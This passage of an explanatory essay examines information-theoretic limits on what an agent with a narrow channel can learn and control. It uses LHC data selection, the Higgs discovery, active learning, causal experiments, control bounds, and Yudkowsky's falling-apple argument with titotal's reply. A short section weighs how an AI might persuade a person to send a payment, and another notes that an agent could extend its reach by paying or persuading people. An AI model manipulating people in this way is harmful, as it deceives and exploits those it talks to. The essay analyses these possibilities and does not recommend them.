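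They have several ways of reducing this risk. ATLAS records some crossings at random. It also records thousands of events a second in a short form that averages 4.5 kilobytes, about 0.3% of the size of a full event. CMS keeps between 2,000 and 20,000 events a second depending on the format, according to *Strategy and performance of the CMS long-lived particle trigger program* (2026). *Probing new physics with dedicated data streams at CMS* (2026) describes a system, still in development, that passes on selected information at the full crossing rate. Hattersley's *LHC delivers a record number of particle collisions in 2025* (2025) reports that new CMS triggers able to record reduced data from every collision have already produced results. These methods help, but physicists still have to guess what will matter when they decide what to keep in a shortened record.

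### The discovery of the Higgs boson

The search for the Higgs boson shows how little of this a person has to read in the end. The Standard Model, the accepted theory of elementary particles, includes a mechanism that gives some of them mass and implies that another particle, the Higgs boson, exists. The theory did not fix the boson's mass, but for any given mass it predicted how often collisions would produce the boson and what it would decay into.

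A Higgs boson decays far too quickly to reach the detector, so physicists look for what it leaves behind. Sometimes it decays into two photons. If their energies are E1 and E2 and the angle between them is θ, physicists can work out the mass of whatever produced them (in units where the speed of light is 1):

m = √(2 E1 E2 (1 − cos θ))

Pairs from Higgs bosons should cluster around one mass, while pairs from other processes should spread out smoothly. Physicists test for this by counting the pairs at each mass and looking for a bump.

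The ATLAS discovery paper used data from 2011 and the spring of 2012. These data came from about a quadrillion (10^15) collisions, by Hattersley's conversion factor. The production rates in the paper imply that about 210,000 of the collisions made a Higgs boson, if it had the expected properties. The physicists ended up with 59,039 photon pairs, of which they expected about 190 to come from Higgs bosons. The number of pairs falls smoothly as the mass of the pair increases, except for a small bump near 126.5 billion electronvolts.

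The collaboration also looked for decays into four electrons or muons, which are much rarer but easier to distinguish from other processes. It found 13 events near the same mass, compared with the roughly 4.9 it expected without a Higgs boson and 10.1 with one. Together, the two types of decay gave a mass of 126.0 billion electronvolts, with statistical and systematic uncertainties of 0.4 billion each. To measure the strength of the evidence, the collaboration also included a third type of decay, which provides little information about the mass. Without a new particle, the probability that random variation would produce an excess at least as strong as the combined one is 1.7 in a billion.

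The final answer contains very little information. Earlier searches had ruled out masses below 600 billion electronvolts, except for some between 116 and 127. ATLAS narrowed that range from 11 billion electronvolts wide to about 1.1 billion, a factor of ten, or a little over three bits. Someone could read the result aloud in under a second. This count leaves out everything a reader must already know to understand the number, but it shows that slow reading was not the main obstacle. The difficult part was building an instrument that could provide those three bits.

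Theory helped a great deal. The physicists knew from it that pairs of energetic photons were worth keeping, so they set the trigger to catch them, and it caught more than 99% of the events that would pass their final selection. They also fixed the two-photon and four-particle analyses before looking at the 2012 data, so that they couldn't adjust them to produce a bump. An unpredicted discovery would have been harder to make through the same narrow interface.

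### How many bits did the builders produce?

Suppose that 10,000 people worked on the LHC and its experiments for 20 years, for 2,000 hours a year, and that each produced ten bits per second throughout. A year of 2,000 hours has 7.2 million seconds, so their total output would be:

10,000 × 10 × 7.2 million × 20 = 14.4 trillion bits

That is 1.8 terabytes, which would fit on a portable hard drive. ATLAS produces 60 terabytes of raw output a second, so it reaches this total in 0.03 seconds. The events that survive the trigger take about five minutes to reach it. heise online's *Milestone at the Large Hadron Collider* reports that the LHC's stored research data have passed an exabyte, more than half a million times the labour total.

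The two figures aren't really comparable. The one for people includes only what an observer could not have predicted about their task, while the one for the detector includes everything it puts out. Much of that output is noise or more examples of processes physicists already understand.

The labour sum could also be too low or too high. It omits the fine adjustments people make without thinking, which matter a great deal when aligning a magnet. It also omits the miners, chip designers and power station workers who supplied the project, and everyone who wrote the textbooks or dug the tunnel for LEP. But it counts everything 10,000 people did at work as a contribution to the machine, when much of it must have been repetition, correspondence and mistakes.

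Even if these estimates are off by a factor of a hundred either way, people can build an instrument with a fairly small amount of deliberate output and then receive vastly more information from it. This lends some support to step 3 of the argument, which says that a narrow interface does not prevent an agent from generating vast knowledge. But one person working at the same rate and hours would need 200,000 years to produce the 14.4 trillion bits.

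### Who knows that the Higgs boson exists?

When so many people divide the work, no member of the collaboration can check all of it. *Epistemic Dependence* (Hardwig, 1985) describes an earlier experiment at the Stanford Linear Accelerator Center on particles containing charm quarks. The report on the experiment had 99 authors. The experimenters looked through about 2.5 million photographs, measured 300,000 events and ended up with 47 charm events. One group spent about 60 person-years analysing about a third of the data.

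Hardwig says that many of the authors would not know how their colleagues had arrived at a given number in the report. The experimenters couldn't make the theoretical revisions that their results might require, most theorists couldn't run the experiment, and neither group could build and maintain the equipment. They relied instead on *epistemic dependence*, in which one person has good reasons to believe that another person has good reasons to believe something. Checking a colleague's competence doesn't remove the dependence, since it usually means asking another expert.

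He thinks this means that either people can know things "vicariously", without having the evidence themselves, or the community knows the result although no individual member does. He suggests that the second may be easier to accept, because it preserves the idea that a knower must understand what it knows and have evidence for it.

The sociologist Karin Knorr Cetina studied CERN's experiments and, in *How Superorganisms Change*, compares them to colonies of social insects. She writes of the "erasure of the individual epistemic subject". Physicists there speak for the whole experiment, and "experiment" means the collaboration together with its detector. She found surprisingly little central command. The detector's requirements set the timetable, and people behaved reliably partly because they expected to work together again on the next experiment. She points out that the comparison has limits,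 because a physicist can leave and find another job, while a honeybee can't survive alone. Her *Epistemic Cultures* (1999) contrasts high-energy physics with molecular biology, where individuals remain the main knowers.

Trust greatly reduces how much people have to tell each other. A team may spend years calibrating part of a detector and then give everyone else a single number with its uncertainty. This lets narrow channels support a very large project, but a mistake can also reach people who have no way to notice it.

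Independent confirmation provides some protection. *Observation of a new boson at a mass of 125 GeV* (2012) reports that the CMS collaboration, using a different detector, found a new particle at 125.3 billion electronvolts. The two masses agree within their uncertainties, and a physicist can see this without being able to check either experiment. But CMS used the same accelerator and much of the same theory, so its result is less independent than one from another laboratory would be.

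If, as in Hardwig's first option, a community knows that the Higgs boson exists, that community has thousands of pairs of hands and a detector that produces 60 terabytes a second, so its interface isn't narrow. If, as in his second, individuals can know it vicariously, then someone with a narrow interface can know a great deal of physics, but only because other people generated the knowledge. Step 3 is about generating knowledge, so neither option supports it for a single agent.

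### One agent or many

The history of accelerators is very good evidence that a population with hands, materials and enough time can extend its interfaces. This took much longer than the 78 years from Lawrence's cyclotron to the LHC's first collisions in 2009, because Lawrence relied on centuries of metalworking, glassmaking and physics. The same history is weak evidence about an agent with a fixed interface, which couldn't attach a galvanometer, rewind a magnet or replace a leaking seal unless its existing channels let it.

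A defender of the argument can reply that a population is many narrow channels joined by intelligence. No physicist had a high-speed connection to the world. People built the LHC by using language, mathematics and planning to combine many channels of ten bits per second each. If intelligence can build an accelerator with 10,000 such channels, perhaps it could build one with a single channel.

The first part of this reply seems right. The slowness of each person's deliberate output did not prevent the project, and without intelligence the same number of hands would not have produced a collider. But going from 10,000 channels to one changes more than the speed. One channel running day and night at ten bits per second would take about 45,000 years to carry the builders' output. A faster channel would solve that, but location would still be a problem, because the builders' channels ended in workshops,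 tunnels and control rooms, where each person could look around and notice what had gone wrong. "Joined by intelligence" is also a little misleading if it suggests one mind that understood the whole. On Knorr Cetina's account, trust and the demands of a shared machine did much to join the builders.

If a single agent instead paid or persuaded people to build the collider, their hands, eyes and workshops would become part of its interface.

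## How much can an agent learn and do through a narrow channel in principle?

Information theory puts exact limits on what an agent with a fixed interface can learn. If the agent can ask only yes-or-no questions, n answers can divide its hypotheses into at most 2^n groups, because there are only 2^n possible sequences of answers. So 33 answers are enough to pick out any one person alive, but 32 are too few, since 2^33 is about 8.6 billion and 2^32 is about 4.3 billion.

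An agent that receives one bit per second gets 86,400 yes-or-no answers a day. In principle, these could separate 2^86,400 hypotheses, a number with about 26,000 digits. A slower channel takes longer to deliver the same number of answers, so counting answers gives a limit on how fast the agent can learn, but no limit on how much it can eventually learn.

The count is also a best case. It assumes that the right hypothesis is on the agent's list, that each answer splits the remaining hypotheses evenly, and that the agent has a way to get each question answered. The last assumption is often the hardest to meet. A physicist in 1950 had no instrument that could answer the yes-or-no question of whether the Higgs boson is heavier than 120 billion electronvolts, and a wider channel to the brain would not have helped.

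### Noise, and what thinking cannot add

Real answers are sometimes wrong. The theory of how much information gets through anyway comes from Shannon (1948), in *A Mathematical Theory of Communication*. A channel's *capacity* is the highest rate at which it can carry information with errors as rare as the user likes. If a channel carries a yes or a no and gets it wrong with probability p, its capacity per answer is:

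C = 1 − H(p), where H(p) = −p log2 p − (1 − p) log2(1 − p)

When 10% of answers are wrong, H(p) is 0.47, so each answer carries 0.53 bits. When half are wrong, the capacity is zero, because the answers are no more informative than coin tosses. A channel that is wrong 90% of the time is as good as one that is right 90% of the time, if the agent knows this and reverses every answer.

For a continuous signal, such as a voltage on a wire, the corresponding formula is C = W log2(1 + S/N), where W is the range of frequencies the channel passes and S/N is signal power divided by noise power. A telephone line that passes 3,100 cycles per second, with a signal a thousand times as powerful as the noise, can carry about 31,000 bits per second. Making the signal a million times as powerful as the noise only doubles that rate.

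Thinking about a reading afterwards does not increase the information in it. This is the *data processing inequality*, which billjackson7 uses to argue that an agent's sensors limit how accurately it can know the state of its surroundings. Let X be the true state of the world, Y the sensor's reading and Z the agent's estimate, which it works out from Y alone. The *mutual information* I(X;Y) is the number of bits by which knowing Y reduces one's uncertainty about X. The inequality is:

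I(X;Z) ≤ I(X;Y)

The agent made the estimate from the reading, so someone who knows the reading learns nothing more about the world from the estimate. The information that the two together provide about the world is therefore exactly I(X;Y). This must be at least as much as the estimate provides alone, which is I(X;Z), so I(X;Z) cannot exceed I(X;Y).

Suppose a thermometer shows only whole degrees and reads 20. No reasoning about that reading alone will reveal whether the room is at 19.8 or 20.3. The agent may know from experience that the room is usually a little warm, but then it is using information from earlier readings. If it can take more readings that differ in useful ways, the coarse scale limits only how fast it can learn the temperature. If a sensor doesn't respond to something at all, as a thermometer doesn't respond to the colour of the walls, the agent can't learn about it from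 that sensor, however many readings it takes.

Intelligence is still useful after a reading has arrived. Most agents get less information from their data than the data contain, and a more intelligent agent can come closer to the bound. It can also choose a better reading to take next.

### What choosing the questions buys

Suppose a substance melts somewhere between 0 and 1,000 degrees, and an agent wants to find the melting point to within a thousandth of a degree, or one part in a million. If the agent can set the temperature, it tries 500 degrees first, then 250 or 750 depending on whether the sample melted. Each trial halves the remaining range, and 2^20 is just over a million, so 20 trials are enough.

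An agent that only sees samples at random temperatures needs far more of them than one that chooses the temperatures. It can only infer that the melting point lies between the hottest sample that stayed solid and the coolest one that melted. After m samples, the gap between those two averages about 2/m of the whole range, so the agent needs about two million samples to narrow it to a millionth. At one sample per second, that takes 23 days instead of 20 seconds. According to *Activized Learning* (2011), log2(m) + 1 chosen questions can match what a learner gets from m random examples, so 21 questions can match a million examples.

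Both agents receive one bit per sample. The second agent wastes nearly all of its bits, because it could have predicted that a sample at 10 degrees would be solid. The first agent also has a little output. Its first setting takes one bit to specify, its second takes two, and so on up to 20 for its twentieth, for a total of 210 bits. That output saves about two million bits of input. Having a very narrow output channel instead of none can therefore matter more than having a wide input channel instead of a narrow one.

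Noise makes the search longer. If one answer in ten is wrong, the agent gets at most 0.53 bits from each answer. Finding one place in a million takes about 19.9 bits, so the agent must ask at least 38 questions to be almost certain of the result. *Noisy Sorting Capacity* (2022) explains that a formula about communication applies here because the unknown position is like a message sent through a noisy channel, and each question uses the channel once.

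Plain halving no longer works, because one wrong answer sends the agent into the wrong half for good. *Sharp Noisy Binary Search with Monotonic Probabilities* (Gretta and Price, 2023) describes a better method. The agent starts by giving every possible position equal weight. It then asks about the point that has half the total weight on each side. If answers are wrong 10% of the time, it multiplies the weights on the side the answer favours by 1.8 and those on the other side by 0.2, then repeats. A wrong answer cuts the weight of the true position to a fifth, but later answers build it up again.

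They also quote Burnashev and Zigangirov's bound on the average number of questions such a search needs. For 99% confidence when one answer in ten is wrong, the bound is about 56. A less thoughtful agent might ask each of the original 20 questions eleven times and go with the majority, which could take 220 questions. Better reasoning therefore saves about three-quarters of the questions over the same channel, but it can't reduce the number much below 38.

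An agent can do the same search with very unreliable answers if it gets enough of them. An answer that is right 51% of the time carries about 0.0003 bits, so the agent would need at least 69,000 answers. Real measurements often become less reliable in this way near the target. Gretta and Price give the example of finding the dose of a substance that kills half of a population. Two doses near the right one kill almost the same fraction, so telling them apart takes many subjects. Their algorithm avoids this by looking for an answer that is close enough.

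### When choosing does not help

Binary search works because the agent learns from every answer whether to go higher or lower. Suppose instead that the substance changes colour only within a band a tenth of a degree wide, somewhere between 0 and 1,000 degrees. Until the agent tests a temperature inside the band, every answer is no, which rules out only temperatures close to the one tested. The first question provides about 0.0015 bits on average, although the channel could carry a full bit. The agent may need 10,000 trials to find the band. After that, about 14 more will locate both edges to within a thousandth of a degree.

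How much a learner gains from choosing its questions therefore depends on what there is to find. In Dasgupta's *Coarse sample complexity bounds for active learning*, the number of questions depends on which hypothesis is true, as well as on the accuracy the learner wants and how the examples are distributed.

The band is harder to find if several conditions have to be right together. If each of three settings must fall in its own band of one part in 10,000, the agent may need a trillion trials, which would take about 32,000 years at one per second. This is formally still a limit on rate, but in practice it prevents the agent from finding the right settings.

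A hint removes most of the difficulty. *Search Improves Label for Active Learning* (2016) considers a learner that can also ask for a counterexample to its current hypotheses. The paper uses intervals like this band to show that such a learner can need exponentially fewer questions. If the agent assumes the substance never changes colour, a counterexample is a temperature at which it does. Naming one temperature out of 10,000 takes about 14 bits and saves the agent up to 10,000 trials.

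Hints can come from another agent or from theory, as they did in the search for the Higgs boson. This is probably the strongest argument in the mathematics of learning that intelligence helps, because an agent can work out a good theory from data it already has and use it to decide where to look. However, this only works if the earlier data are relevant to the new question.

### How many things an agent can change at once

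An agent that only watches two quantities rise and fall together generally can't tell which one affects the other, or whether something else affects both. It can often find out by *intervention*, setting one of the quantities itself and seeing what follows. If it picks the values at random, nothing else influences that quantity, so anything that still varies with it must be one of its effects.

When there are many variables, it matters how many the agent can set at once. Eberhardt, Glymour and Scheines (2012), in *On the Number of Experiments Sufficient and in the Worst Case Necessary*, work out how many experiments it takes to find all the causal relations among N variables. One of their examples is a set of genes that may turn one another up or down. In each experiment, the agent randomises some variables and observes the rest.

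What an experiment reveals about a pair of variables depends on which of them the agent sets:

- If it sets exactly one, it learns whether that one directly affects the other.
- If it sets neither, it learns whether there is a direct connection between them, but not necessarily in which direction.
- If it sets both, it learns nothing about the connection.

In the worst case, the agent has to test each pair of variables twice. It can either set each variable in turn while leaving the other alone, or set one of them in one experiment and neither in another. Setting one variable at a time takes N − 1 experiments for N variables, so 1,000 variables take 999. Eberhardt and colleagues state that choosing each experiment based on the results of earlier ones cannot reduce this number in the worst case.

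An agent that can set any number of variables at once needs only ten experiments. It can give each variable a different ten-digit binary label, leaving out the label that is all ones. In the first experiment it sets every variable whose first digit is 1, in the second every variable whose second digit is 1, and so on. Any two labels differ in at least one digit, so some experiment sets exactly one of the pair. Leaving out the all-ones label guarantees that every pair also gets a second useful test. For N variables, the number of experiments needed is log2(N), rounded down, plus one.

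Eberhardt and colleagues also give a formula for cases in between, where the agent can set at most k variables and k is less than half of N:

(N/k − 1) + (N/2k) log2 k

For N = 1,000 the results are as follows.

| Variables the agent can set at once | Experiments needed in the worst case |
|---|---|
| 1 | 999 |
| 10 | about 265 |
| 100 | about 42 |
| 500 or more | 10 |

If each experiment takes a week, the narrowest agent needs 19 years and the widest needs ten weeks. Intelligence cannot remove this rate limit, because the figures already assume the best possible plan.

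An agent that can only observe may be unable to learn which variables cause which. If every variable is directly connected to every other, observation alone gives no information about the direction of causation. When some connections are missing, the agent can sometimes work out the direction by observation. For example, dead batteries and broken bulbs are unrelated across torches in general, but among torches that don't light, those with good batteries are more likely to have broken bulbs. The agent can infer from this pattern that both faults cause torches not to light.

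The theorem assumes away hidden common causes, feedback loops and biased samples. It also assumes that the agent learns exactly which variables are independent of each other in each experiment. In practice, this takes many repetitions and some statistical judgement, so even if ten experiments are enough, each could have to be very large.

An agent also doesn't need a fast channel to set 500 variables at once. If the apparatus can hold its settings, an agent sending one bit per second can specify the state of 1,000 switches in under 17 minutes and then start the experiment. But the answer can take much longer to receive. Even if the agent knew the causal order of 1,000 variables, each of their 499,500 pairs might or might not be directly connected. The full answer can therefore contain at least 499,500 bits, which take nearly six days to arrive at one bit per second. This assumes that a machine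 near the instruments has already reduced the raw measurements to a list of connections.

### Information and control

Similar limits apply to changing the world. In control theory, a system is *controllable* if the controller's inputs can move it from its present state to any other, and *observable* if the readings are enough to determine its state.

Touchette and Lloyd, in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Control*, connect these ideas with Shannon's. They measure control by how much it reduces uncertainty about a system's state, because steering something into a chosen state means making its final state more predictable than its initial one. Their theorem is:

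ΔH(closed) ≤ ΔH(open) + I(X;C)

A controller that observes a system before acting can reduce uncertainty about it by at most ΔH(open) + I(X;C). ΔH(open) is the greatest reduction it can achieve without observing, and I(X;C) is the number of bits the observation provides. Each bit the controller gathers therefore adds at most one bit of control.

Their example is a system with two states, which the controller can switch or leave alone, like a coin under a cup. If the coin is equally likely to be heads or tails, a controller that can't look is just as uncertain after turning it over as before. A controller that looks first can turn the coin over only when it shows tails and so get heads every time, using one bit of information to remove one bit of uncertainty.

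Touchette and Lloyd's *Information-theoretic approach to the study of control systems* analyzes a controller whose sensor can make mistakes. If the sensor is wrong 10% of the time, the coin ends up tails 10% of the time, which leaves 0.47 bits of uncertainty. The controller has removed 0.53 bits, which equals the capacity of the noisy sensor channel.

A controller with a device that pushed the coin to heads from either side could remove the whole bit of uncertainty without looking. As Touchette and Lloyd note, an action that sends every starting state to the same final state requires no information about where the system started. The second law of thermodynamics requires uncertainty to increase by at least as much elsewhere, usually as heat, but that increase doesn't have to pass through the controller's channel. The theorem's term for control without observation covers such cases, but it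 is easy to overlook. *Information-theoretic formulation of dynamical systems* (2021) describes the theorem as bounding control by mutual information and does not mention this term.

### When the world will not wait

A rate limit can become a bar when the world keeps changing, and for some systems control theory gives the exact threshold.

Suppose an object's distance from its target grows by half between one message and the next, and random jolts also move it by up to one centimetre. If the controller knows that the object is within four centimetres of the target, then by the next step the object could be up to six centimetres away, on either side. The controller learns which side from a single bit and pushes the object three centimetres in the opposite direction. The object is then within three centimetres of the target, and a jolt can take it back to four at most. The controller can repeat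 this forever, using one bit per step.

If the distance grew by a factor of 2.5 instead, one bit per step would not be enough, because uncertainty would grow 2.5 times at each step and each bit would only halve it. Kostina, Peres and colleagues (2018) prove the general result for systems of this kind in *Exact minimum number of bits to stabilize a linear system*. If deviations grow by a factor of *a* at each step, the controller needs to be able to receive ⌊*a*⌋ + 1 different messages per step, where ⌊*a*⌋ is *a* rounded down to a whole number. One bit can distinguish two messages, so it is enough whenever deviations grow by a factor of less than 2.

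They show that this holds even when jolts have no maximum size, as long as very large ones are rare enough. The controller uses most of its bits to determine which side the object is on, but sometimes uses one to check whether the object is still within the expected range. If it isn't, the controller searches wider and wider ranges until it finds the object again.

When a system can drift in several independent ways, the channel capacities needed to correct each one add up. *Invariance Properties of Controlled Stochastic Nonlinear Systems under Information Constraints* (2019) describes the standard *data-rate theorem* for linear systems without noise. The smallest sufficient capacity is the sum of the logarithms of all the growth factors greater than one. A stick whose lean doubles every tenth of a second needs about ten bits per second, while a system whose deviation doubles every hour needs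 about one bit per hour. Below the required rate, no controller, however intelligent, can keep the system near its target.

This limit on control depends on how fast the channel is relative to how fast the world changes. An agent with a slow channel can still control things that change slowly.

### The robot and the ready-made machine

billjackson7's robot, which has to arrange ten objects on an 8 by 8 grid at one bit per second while they drift out of place within ten seconds, faces a bar of this kind. In ten seconds it can send ten bits, which select one of 1,024 possibilities. Sixty bits distinguish more than a billion billion arrangements. The robot could keep one object in place, since that takes six bits every ten seconds, and spend its remaining four bits on part of the instruction for a second.

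The number of bits needed depends on the task as well as the table. It is sixty if the ten objects are all different and can share squares. If the objects are interchangeable and each needs its own square, there are about 150 billion arrangements, and choosing one takes 38 bits, which is still too many for ten seconds.

The larger assumption is that every movement has to be specified through the channel while the objects drift. If somebody had already given the robot a camera, a fast arm, a local computer and a stored plan of the desired arrangement, a single bit meaning "start" would trigger the whole job, and the computer would have the arm put objects back as they drifted.

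If the table had ten hollows in the right places, vibration would help interchangeable objects settle into them. Touchette and Lloyd describe this kind of action, which needs no information about the starting state.

The agent might also send a new plan slowly and have the machine carry it out quickly. Bits stored in memory do not drift, so after a minute the machine would have all sixty bits of the plan and could execute it at its own speed. The submarine crews in billjackson7's story did something similar when they recorded a message first and then transmitted it in a burst. If the machine already held 1,024 plans, the agent could select any of them by sending ten bits.

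The length of the instruction an agent has to send therefore depends on what the world can already do. The same arrangement takes sixty bits to specify on a bare table, ten bits if it is one of 1,024 stored plans, and one bit if only the starting signal is missing. If the agent had to build the machinery that makes the shorter instructions possible through its own channel, it would have to send a longer instruction earlier. But if the machinery already exists for other reasons, the agent can use it without sending that instruction. We can infer little about what an agent can do from a bound in bits per second until we know what is at the other end of the channel.

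This point bears on billjackson7's argument that "hypnotic" persuasion by an AI seems unlikely. An AI talking to a person might have a few hundred bits per second in each direction, and getting the person to act may take hours or days, during which friends and events will also influence them. The argument seems strong against steering someone's every thought. It is weaker against persuading someone to do one familiar thing, such as sending a payment, because the person already knows how to do it and the AI only has to supply a reason. The difficulty is then finding a reason that works, which these bounds do not measure.

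### Knowledge without new data

The limits so far concern information about the state of the world, and a mathematical proof doesn't require any. If a theorem follows from a set of axioms, it is true whenever the axioms are true. Someone who accepted the axioms and could see all their consequences would already assign the theorem a probability of one, so learning it would reduce their uncertainty by zero bits. Yet people do learn things from proofs, a puzzle philosophers call the "scandal of deduction".

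The number 2^67 − 1, or 147,573,952,589,676,412,927, is the product of 193,707,721 and 761,838,257,287. The expression 2^67 − 1 already determines these factors, so stating them adds no information in Shannon's sense. Anyone can check the multiplication with pencil and paper, but a person looking for the factors by trying one odd divisor per second would take about three years to reach the smaller one.

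Mathematical knowledge can greatly shorten the search. The rules of arithmetic imply that every factor of this number is one more than a multiple of 134. Someone who knew this would reach the smaller factor after about 1.4 million trials, or 17 days at the same pace. This reduces the time by a factor of 67, though neither search uses new information about the world.

The puzzle arises because Shannon's measure ignores the work of drawing conclusions. It describes an ideal observer who immediately sees everything that follows from what they know. Real agents don't, so they can be uncertain about things their information already settles, and thinking can reduce that uncertainty. This is consistent with the data processing inequality, which limits what an agent can learn about the world from its readings but doesn't measure the work needed to see what those readings imply.

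A narrow interface therefore does little to limit an agent's progress in mathematics. The agent needs enough input to receive the axioms and the problem, which may be a few thousand bits. After that, its progress depends on its reasoning, memory and time. This is the strongest mathematical support for step 4 of the argument, that intelligence is the main limit.

A narrow channel can still delay an agent in sharing what it has found. If each character takes about one bit, a million-character proof would take more than 11 days to send at one bit per second. The agent already knows the result while it is sending the proof.

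Deduction also produces knowledge about physical things, but it depends on premises that came from somewhere else. For example, anyone who knew Newton's laws and the law for the force on a moving charge could derive the formula for a cyclotron's orbits without building anything. But the formula fails close to the speed of light, because Newton's laws are inaccurate there. Rechecking the reasoning would not have revealed the problem, because it contained no mistake.

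## Could a perfect reasoner work out physics from a few images?

Deduction can't correct a false premise, so an agent needs some observations to learn how the physical world behaves. *That Alien Message*, a 2008 parable by Eliezer Yudkowsky, makes the strongest case that it might need very few.

The story takes place on an Earth where the average IQ is 140 by our standards and one person in a thousand is a potential Einstein. One night, stars begin to change brightness, one every 1.005 seconds. Each becomes exactly 256 times brighter or 256 times dimmer, so each change gives observers one bit. The flickering stops after about seven weeks and 32 × 512 × 256 = 4,194,304 bits, which is half a megabyte, less than a typical phone photograph.

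People work out the layout from repetition alone. Successive groups of 32 bits resemble each other, and the first two differ in only 7 bits. After 512 groups, at bit 16,385, the message starts to approximately repeat itself, so they arrange the groups as cells in rows of 512. Each cell divides into four groups of eight bits, and one way of reading these as whole numbers makes neighbouring cells most alike. The obvious guess is a picture in four colours, although cells differ less from side to side than up and down, which nobody would expect of an ordinary picture.

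After years of work, two theories remain. One is that the grid is a projection of objects in a five-dimensional space, where three of the dimensions behave differently from the other two. The other is that it shows a cellular automaton, a grid of cells that change step by step according to a fixed rule. The scientists guard against theories that merely fit existing data by showing bright students only the first 32 rows and checking how well the students' models predict the other 224.

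Ten years later a second grid arrives, and its first 128 bits are enough to settle the question. They fit small movements of objects in the five-dimensional space and look nothing like the next step of any of the leading automata. Physicists then propose laws of motion. The third grid arrives after another ten years and shows how the objects accelerate, so the physicists make major revisions to their laws. The fourth grid adds little, and the fifth looks almost exactly as the physicists expected.

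Yudkowsky argues that even Einstein used what he saw very inefficiently. A *Bayesian* reasoner gives every hypothesis a probability and adjusts it according to how well the hypothesis predicted the evidence. Yudkowsky claims that a Bayesian superintelligence with a webcam would invent general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, by the third frame of a falling apple. It might rank the theory below Newton's, but the theory would be "a hypothesis under direct consideration". It might even guess the theory from the first frame, if that frame showed a bent blade of grass.

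The physicists in the story succeed because the author decided that they would, so their success isn't evidence that real physicists could do the same. Their data are also unusually clean, with no errors in any of the four million bits. Even in the story, the physicists still have two possible theories after ten years of thought, and they need 128 new bits to choose between them. Those bits are enough because the physicists have already worked out both theories, which predict different things.

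### The perfect reasoner

Yudkowsky's standard of perfect reasoning is *Solomonoff induction*, which the mathematician Ray Solomonoff proposed in the 1960s. It treats each hypothesis as a computer program that prints out observations. A program L bits long starts with a weight of:

2^−L

A program ten bits longer than another therefore starts with about a thousandth of the other's weight. As observations arrive, the reasoner discards every program whose output doesn't match them. It predicts the next observation by combining the surviving programs' predictions in proportion to their weights.

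Suppose the observations so far are 0101010101. A program that prints "01" forever fits these observations, and so does one that prints those ten digits and then only ones. The second program is longer because it needs an instruction to change its behaviour after ten digits, so the reasoner gives it less weight and mostly expects the next digit to be 0. This weighting is a precise version of Occam's razor, the rule to prefer simpler explanations.

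If two programs print exactly the same observations, more observations never change their relative weights, so even a billion frames of film can't help the reasoner choose between the theories they encode.

No machine could carry out Solomonoff induction in full. Some programs run forever without printing anything more, and no general method can identify all of them, so the reasoner could wait forever for a program's next digit. Yudkowsky uses Solomonoff induction only as an upper limit. He would bet that even a superintelligence won't come close to it, although he doesn't trust his ability to set limits on superintelligences.

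The number of bits in the footage is no obstacle either. A single webcam frame of 640 by 480 pixels, with 24 bits per pixel, could in principle distinguish between 2^7,372,800 hypotheses. But Yudkowsky himself says the bits must not be redundant and must be correlated with what the reasoner is trying to learn. A redundant message carries no more information than its compressed version. The best-known reply to him is largely about how badly footage of an apple meets these two conditions.

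### What three frames contain

The pseudonymous computational physicist titotal replied in the 2023 post *Could a superintelligence deduce general relativity from a falling apple?* The post grants that a superintelligence would learn a great deal from the first frames. If the apple turns slightly between two frames, marks near its centre move farther than marks near its edge, and some marks disappear at one side while new ones appear at the other. These changes are enough to suggest that the apple is a solid, three-dimensional object.

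It takes at least three frames to show acceleration. At 30 frames per second, an apple that starts from rest in the first frame falls about 0.5 centimetres by the second frame and about another 1.6 by the third, so it is speeding up.

After that, each new frame adds very little. Once the reasoner has concluded that the acceleration is constant, it can predict frame 21 from the first 20. titotal compares this to taking a photograph in a dark room with the lens cap on, where a 400-megapixel camera reveals hardly more than a toy one.

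The footage also fits many theories. The ground might exert a constant force on everything, or objects might simply accelerate downwards unless something stops them. The camera might be on a spaceship with its engines running. This last possibility slightly weakens titotal's argument, because Einstein's route to general relativity began with the idea that someone in a closed box can't tell gravity from steady acceleration. A reasoner that noticed the resemblance would have a clue to general relativity, but still no evidence that masses attract each other or curve space.

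Newton's explanation requires a body outside the picture that is about 10^25 times as heavy as anything in it and whose centre is millions of times farther away. A reasoner could consider such a body, since it has no reason to think that the world stops at the edge of the frame, but nothing in the footage suggests that one exists.

The reasoner also can't see how the force depends on distance. One commenter argues that an inverse-square force is a natural guess in three dimensions. titotal agrees that it would be worth considering, but replies that three frames don't show the force varying with distance. Over a fall of one metre, the Earth's pull grows by about three parts in ten million, far too little for a webcam to detect.

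### The pull between two apples

Two falling apples appear to count against Newton, because they accelerate in the same direction and not towards each other. They do attract each other, but extremely weakly. For two apples of 0.1 kilograms, half a metre apart, the force is:

F = Gm²/r² = (6.67 × 10^−11 × 0.1²) / 0.5² = 2.7 × 10^−12 newtons

Dividing the force by the mass of one apple gives an acceleration of 2.7 × 10^−11 metres per second squared. titotal's figure is about a tenth of this, apparently because the post uses the force as the acceleration. With the correct value, each apple would move 1.3 nanometres in ten seconds, about the width of 13 hydrogen atoms. If nothing else acted on them, the apples would meet after about 30 hours, not the five days titotal gives.

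The correction doesn't change the argument. By titotal's estimate, a gentle breeze pushes on an apple with about 0.02 newtons, which is more than seven billion times the gravitational force between the two apples. Averaging over an enormous number of videos might remove random gusts, but two apples side by side also change the flow of air around them. If that flow drew them together slightly, averaging would not distinguish that pull from gravity.

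Henry Cavendish measured this kind of attraction in 1797 and 1798, using apparatus built for the purpose. He hung a rod from a thin wire, with a small lead ball at each end, and placed a much heavier ball near each small one. The wire held the rod up against the Earth's pull, so even a weak sideways force could twist the wire. Each heavy ball weighed about 160 kilograms and pulled 1,600 times as hard as an apple would at the same distance. An enclosure kept out draughts.

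Cavendish could also move the heavy balls to the other side of the small ones, which reversed the twist. This intervention ruled out many other explanations, since moving the balls would not have reversed the effect of a steady draught or a crooked wire. Choosing a side takes only one bit, but a superintelligence watching apples through a webcam has no such apparatus and can't ask for any.

Distinguishing Einstein's theory from Newton's is even harder. titotal cites the orbit of Mercury, whose closest point to the Sun shifts slightly more each century than Newton's theory predicts. The usual figure for the excess is 43 arcseconds, or about a hundredth of a degree, though titotal gives 38. Astronomers needed telescopes and long records to find it. For an apple falling 2.2 centimetres near the ground, relativity changes Newton's prediction by roughly one part in a billion, which is less than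 the width of an atom.

### Is general relativity simpler than it looks?

If the footage can't separate the theories, a Solomonoff reasoner has to rank them by simplicity. In the comments on *Could a superintelligence deduce general relativity from a falling apple?*, one reader doubts that Newton's theory would win. Both theories predict very nearly the same attraction between everyday objects, so even measuring it would not favour either. And Einstein's field equation fits on one line:

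Rμν − ½Rgμν + Λgμν = κTμν

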